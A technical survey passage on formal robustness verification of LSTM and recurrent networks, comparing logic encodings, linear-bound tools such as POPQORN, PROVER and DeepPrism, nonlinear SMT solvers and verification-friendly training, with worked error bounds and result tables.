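In an LSTM, the error can grow even if the forget gate only preserves the memory. The cell state can gain up to 1 per step, so it may be as large as t − 1 before step t. If the approximate forget gate is off by δ, the product f_t · c_{t−1} is off by up to δ(t − 1), and over k steps these errors can add up to δk(k − 1)/2. For δ = 0.003, that is 0.135 after ten steps and 1.3 after thirty, without counting errors in the other gates. This is a worst case, and the final tanh reduces much of the error when the cell state is large, because it is almost flat there.

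Adding margins to the thresholds makes a proof about the approximation valid for the real network, as it would for the "exclusive or" network. If the neuron with w = 2 produces the score, thresholds of 0.72 before the perturbation and 0.53 after it allow for the error of 0.024 and show that the real network's Yes answers are robust at 3/4. For w = 4 and ten steps, the thresholds would have to be 0.63 and 0.62, which are so close that hardly any network could pass the test, however robust it is.

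Another option, derived here from Preto and Finger's method and not published by them, avoids computing the total error in advance. Instead of fixing a product to an approximate value, the side conditions enclose it. For any truth values x and y,

max(0, x + y − 1) ≤ xy ≤ min(x, y).

For x and y between 0 and 1, the product xy is at least max(0, x + y − 1), the value of X ⊙ Y, and at most min(x, y), the value of X ∧ Y. If a variable P stands for the product, these bounds become the conditions (X ⊙ Y) → P and P → (X ∧ Y). Every computation of the network satisfies them, so any entailment valid under these conditions also holds for the network. The same method works for the sigmoid, using 18 linear pieces and a band of width 0.024 around the function.

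However, P can now differ from the true product. At x = y = 1/2, the product is 1/4, but the conditions allow P to be anything from 0 to 1/2. A failed entailment may therefore be a false alarm. Dividing the unit square into 16 equal boxes, with suitable bounds for each, reduces the widest gap between the bounds from 1/2 to 1/32 but adds more cases.

### Logics with a product connective

A logic can also include multiplication from the start. Heiman and colleagues study ReLU-polynomials, which are expressions built from variables and rational constants by addition, multiplication and ReLU. An example is ReLU(x + xy) + y, which equals 5 at x = 3 and y = 0.5. They prove that, after values are scaled down to the range from 0 to 1, these expressions have the same power as Rational Pavelka logic with an added product conjunction, where φ × ψ has the value xy if φ has the value x and ψ has the value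 y. Without the product, Rational Pavelka logic matches ReLU networks in the same sense.

The logic ŁΠ½ extends Łukasiewicz logic with the product conjunction, a product implication and the constant 1/2. The product implication from x to y has the value 1 if x ≤ y and y/x otherwise, so it can express division. For example, 1/4 can be formed from 1/2 as a product and 3/4 as a sum, and the implication from 3/4 to 1/4 has the value 1/3. Dividing variables can produce functions that no ReLU-polynomial computes, so Heiman and colleagues allow only constants inside the product implication. With this restriction, the logic again has the same expressive power as the ReLU-polynomials.

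The product connective can encode gates exactly. If I stores the gate value i and G stores a candidate g as (g + 1)/2, the formula (I × G) ⊕ (Z_{1/2} × ¬I) stores i·g as (i·g + 1)/2. For i = 0.8 and g = −0.5, its value is 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3, which represents −0.4. But neither logic can express the sigmoid, because polynomials and fractions of polynomials cannot produce an exponential function. An LSTM can be encoded exactly only if its sigmoid and tanh functions are replaced with piecewise linear ones.

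Such an encoding is also harder to decide. If we give every subformula its own variable, satisfiability becomes the question of whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. The general form of this problem is called the existential theory of the reals, and it is NP-hard and solvable with polynomial memory. Heiman and colleagues note that Enrico Marchioni and Franco Montagna showed that statements about all real numbers translate into ŁΠ½, so deciding formulas in that logic necessarily involves the full difficulty of real arithmetic.

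A satisfiable formula of Łukasiewicz logic always has a solution in fractions of moderate length, but this is no longer true when formulas can include multiplication. The formula (X × X) ↔ Z_{1/2} forces x to be 1/√2, which is irrational. Even when the solution is in fractions, they can be very long. If a chain of variables starts at 1/2 and each is the square of the one before, the tenth squaring gives 1/2¹⁰²⁴ and the thirtieth gives a number with over a billion binary digits, whereas doubling a value thirty times adds only thirty.

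In an LSTM with piecewise linear activations, the gates at the first step have degree 1 in the inputs, the cell state has degree 2 and the hidden state has degree 3. The hidden state's degree triples with each further step, reaching 9 after two steps and 3¹⁰, or 59,049, after ten.

### Enclosing gates between planes

Verifiers that work directly on gated networks also enclose each product, but they use two planes instead of a list of cases. *POPQORN* (Ko, Lyu and colleagues, 2019) gave the first robustness guarantees for LSTMs and GRUs. For every product such as σ(v)·tanh(z), it first computes the ranges of v and z, then searches by gradient descent for one plane above the curved surface and one below it. Starting from the output, it replaces each product with the appropriate plane until only a linear function of the inputs remains, whose extreme values are easy to find.

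Ko and colleagues tested the tool on handwritten digits, cutting each image into strips that the network reads one after another. The table shows averages for LSTMs with 32 units, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. An attack is a search for a perturbation that changes the network's answer.

| Steps | Perturbation proved safe | Perturbation at which an attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0202 | 0.2546 |
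| 7 | 0.0165 | 0.2635 |
| 14 | 0.0099 | 0.3148 |

The true limit lies between the two columns. The gap between them grows from a factor of about 13 to about 32, mostly because the proved bound shrinks while the attacks don't become any easier. The bound shrinks because errors accumulate again, this time in the planes.

In 2021 *Cert-RNN*, by Du, Ji and colleagues, replaced the separate ranges with zonotopes, which record how values depend on each other. Suppose x = 0.5 + 0.1e and y = 0.5 − 0.1e, where e is the same unknown number between −1 and 1 in both. Separate ranges show only that x + y lies between 0.8 and 1.2, while the zonotope shows that it is exactly 1. For an LSTM with seven steps, the average running time fell from about 25 hours to 1.5 hours. The proved bounds rose from 0.0152 to 0.0187 with a single step, but only from 0.0054 to 0.0056 with seven. These tests perturbed only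 one step of each sequence.

Du and colleagues also tried bounding the two factors of each product separately and multiplying the results. With seven steps, this lowered the proved bound from 0.0056 to 0.0031. A Łukasiewicz encoding that approximates the sigmoid, tanh and product separately would probably weaken the bound similarly.

PROVER, the tool of Ryou and colleagues, finds its lower and upper planes by linear programming. For the lower plane, it samples points on the curved surface, computes the closest plane that stays below all of them, and then shifts that plane down by the largest amount it rises above the surface between the samples. It can find this amount exactly by checking the corners and the points where the derivatives are zero. It finds the upper plane the same way.

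Choosing the closest planes for each product does not always give the best bound for the whole network. In an example from Ryou and colleagues with one LSTM cell, the goal is to prove that the second output always exceeds the first. With the closest planes, the guaranteed minimum difference is −0.11, so the proof fails. PROVER computes five candidate planes for each product and uses gradient descent to find the mixture that gives the best final bound. This raises the guaranteed minimum to 0.01, and the proof succeeds.

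For perturbations of 0.01 at every step, PROVER proved 91% of the tested digit images robust with four steps and 63% with seven. It also handled a motion-sensor classifier with four LSTM layers of 256 units. A third network recognised only 80% of recordings of 35 spoken commands. Among recordings that this network classified correctly, PROVER proved 75% robust to noise 110 decibels below the recording and 46% robust to noise 100 decibels below. Even the louder noise has only 1/100,000 of the recording's amplitude, far less than ordinary background noise.

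### Progress since 2021

PROVER computes the upper and lower planes separately. DeepPrism, the tool Lin, Chen and colleagues present in *Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification* (2025), computes them together and minimises a combination of their tilt and the volume between them. Lin, Chen and colleagues compared it with PROVER and with the zonotope-based tool from *RNN-Guard* (2023). The table gives the percentage of inputs each tool proved robust using one pair of planes per product.

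| Task | Perturbation | RNN-Guard | PROVER | DeepPrism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 4 steps | 0.012 | 40 | 45 | 83 |
| Digits, 7 steps | 0.012 | 7 | 14 | 53 |
| Film reviews | 0.05 | 51 | 77 | 84 |
| Spoken commands | −100 dB | 20 | 44 | 46 |

The gain is large for images but almost disappears for speech. It also shrinks when both tools mix several planes, as PROVER does in its stronger version. Dividing the range of each product more finely helped more. For a two-layer network and perturbations of 0.02, DeepPrism proved 20% of the digits robust with PROVER's four triangles. With 16 rectangles, it proved 64% in less than twice the time.

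Splitting into cases is the other way to tighten the planes. A ReLU neuron is exactly linear on each side of a split at 0. A smooth activation function stays curved on both sides, so each split reduces the error without eliminating it, and 0 may not be the best place to split. Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, compute good splitting points in advance and store them in a table that the verifier uses during the search. In an LSTM, one split of the cell state can tighten two planes at once, because the cell state is an input to both a tanh and the next product. The method is now part of α,β-CROWN. Its largest reported effect was on a feedforward network with sine activations, where the share of proved cases rose from 4% to 60%.

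The splitting method of Lin and Hong also works for simple recurrent networks with tanh. It splits the selected neurons at early steps first, so that the tighter bounds carry over to later steps.

### Solvers for nonlinear arithmetic

Some SMT solvers accept products and exponential functions directly, so the user doesn't have to choose an approximation. One common method starts with rough linear constraints and refines them where necessary. Suppose we want to know whether σ(s) can reach 0.9 for some s ≤ 2. At first, the solver uses only the constraint that σ(s) lies between 0 and 1, and proposes s = 2 with the value 0.9. It then computes σ(2), which is about 0.8808, and adds the constraint that σ(s) is at most 0.881 whenever s ≤ 2. No solution remains, so σ(s) can't reach 0.9 in this range.

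Other solvers report either that no solution exists or that one exists if every constraint may be violated by a small amount. A proof of robustness needs the first answer, which is exact. The second may be a false alarm.

These methods avoid a fundamental difficulty with the exponential function. Łukasiewicz logic and real arithmetic with products are both decidable, but whether real arithmetic remains decidable when the exponential function is added is a much harder question. Angus Macintyre and Alex Wilkie proved in 1996 that it does if Schanuel's conjecture in number theory is true. Even then, a decision procedure might be too slow to use.

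In *Verifying Neural Networks with Non-Linear SMT Solvers*, Guidotti, Pandolfo and Pulina (2023) used computer-vision tasks to test whether current solvers can efficiently handle networks with such activations. LSTMs are harder still, because their gates multiply values together and each step feeds the outputs of its curved functions into the next. All the LSTM results reported above come from tools that use linear bounds.

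### Changing the network before training

Training the network with piecewise linear activations avoids approximation errors, because the formulas then describe the deployed network itself. Training also adjusts the weights to these activations. Replacing the sigmoids with three-piece functions after training would instead change every gate by up to 0.076.

The software library Keras used that version, max(0, min(1, 0.2s + 0.5)), for years as the default for LSTM gates. This suggests that such networks can be useful, but it doesn't show how much accuracy they lose. The published work on Łukasiewicz encodings doesn't appear to measure that loss for recurrent networks.

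Changing the activations also leaves the products in place. If c is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, a designer could replace f · c with a connective of the logic. Both f ⊙ c and f ∧ c agree with the product when the gate is fully open or fully closed, but not in between. If f and c are both 0.5, the product is 0.25, whereas f ⊙ c is 0, which erases the memory at once, and f ∧ c is 0.5, so the memory never fades. How well a network with such gates would learn is an open question.

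The simplest solution is to remove the gates. In tests by Du and colleagues, simple recurrent networks with tanh reached 76% accuracy on film reviews, compared with 82% for LSTMs of the same width, 90% compared with 93% on toxic comments, and 94% compared with 98% on malicious web addresses. The simple networks also had larger proved bounds, 0.0207 compared with 0.0080 on the film reviews. Du and colleagues suspect that the products in the LSTM amplify the approximation error, so the difference in bounds may reflect the verifier more than the networks. Replacing tanh with a ReLU or truncated identity could change the accuracy again.

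Training can also make a network easier to verify without changing its activation functions, by penalising weights for which the computed bounds are loose. *RNN-Guard* notes that this lowers accuracy on unperturbed inputs and that developers usually balance the two goals. In tests by Du and colleagues, accuracy changed little. For the simple network that detects toxic comments, such training raised the proved bound from 0.0205 to 0.0416, and accuracy went from 90% to 91%. For detecting malicious web addresses, accuracy fell from 94% to 92%.
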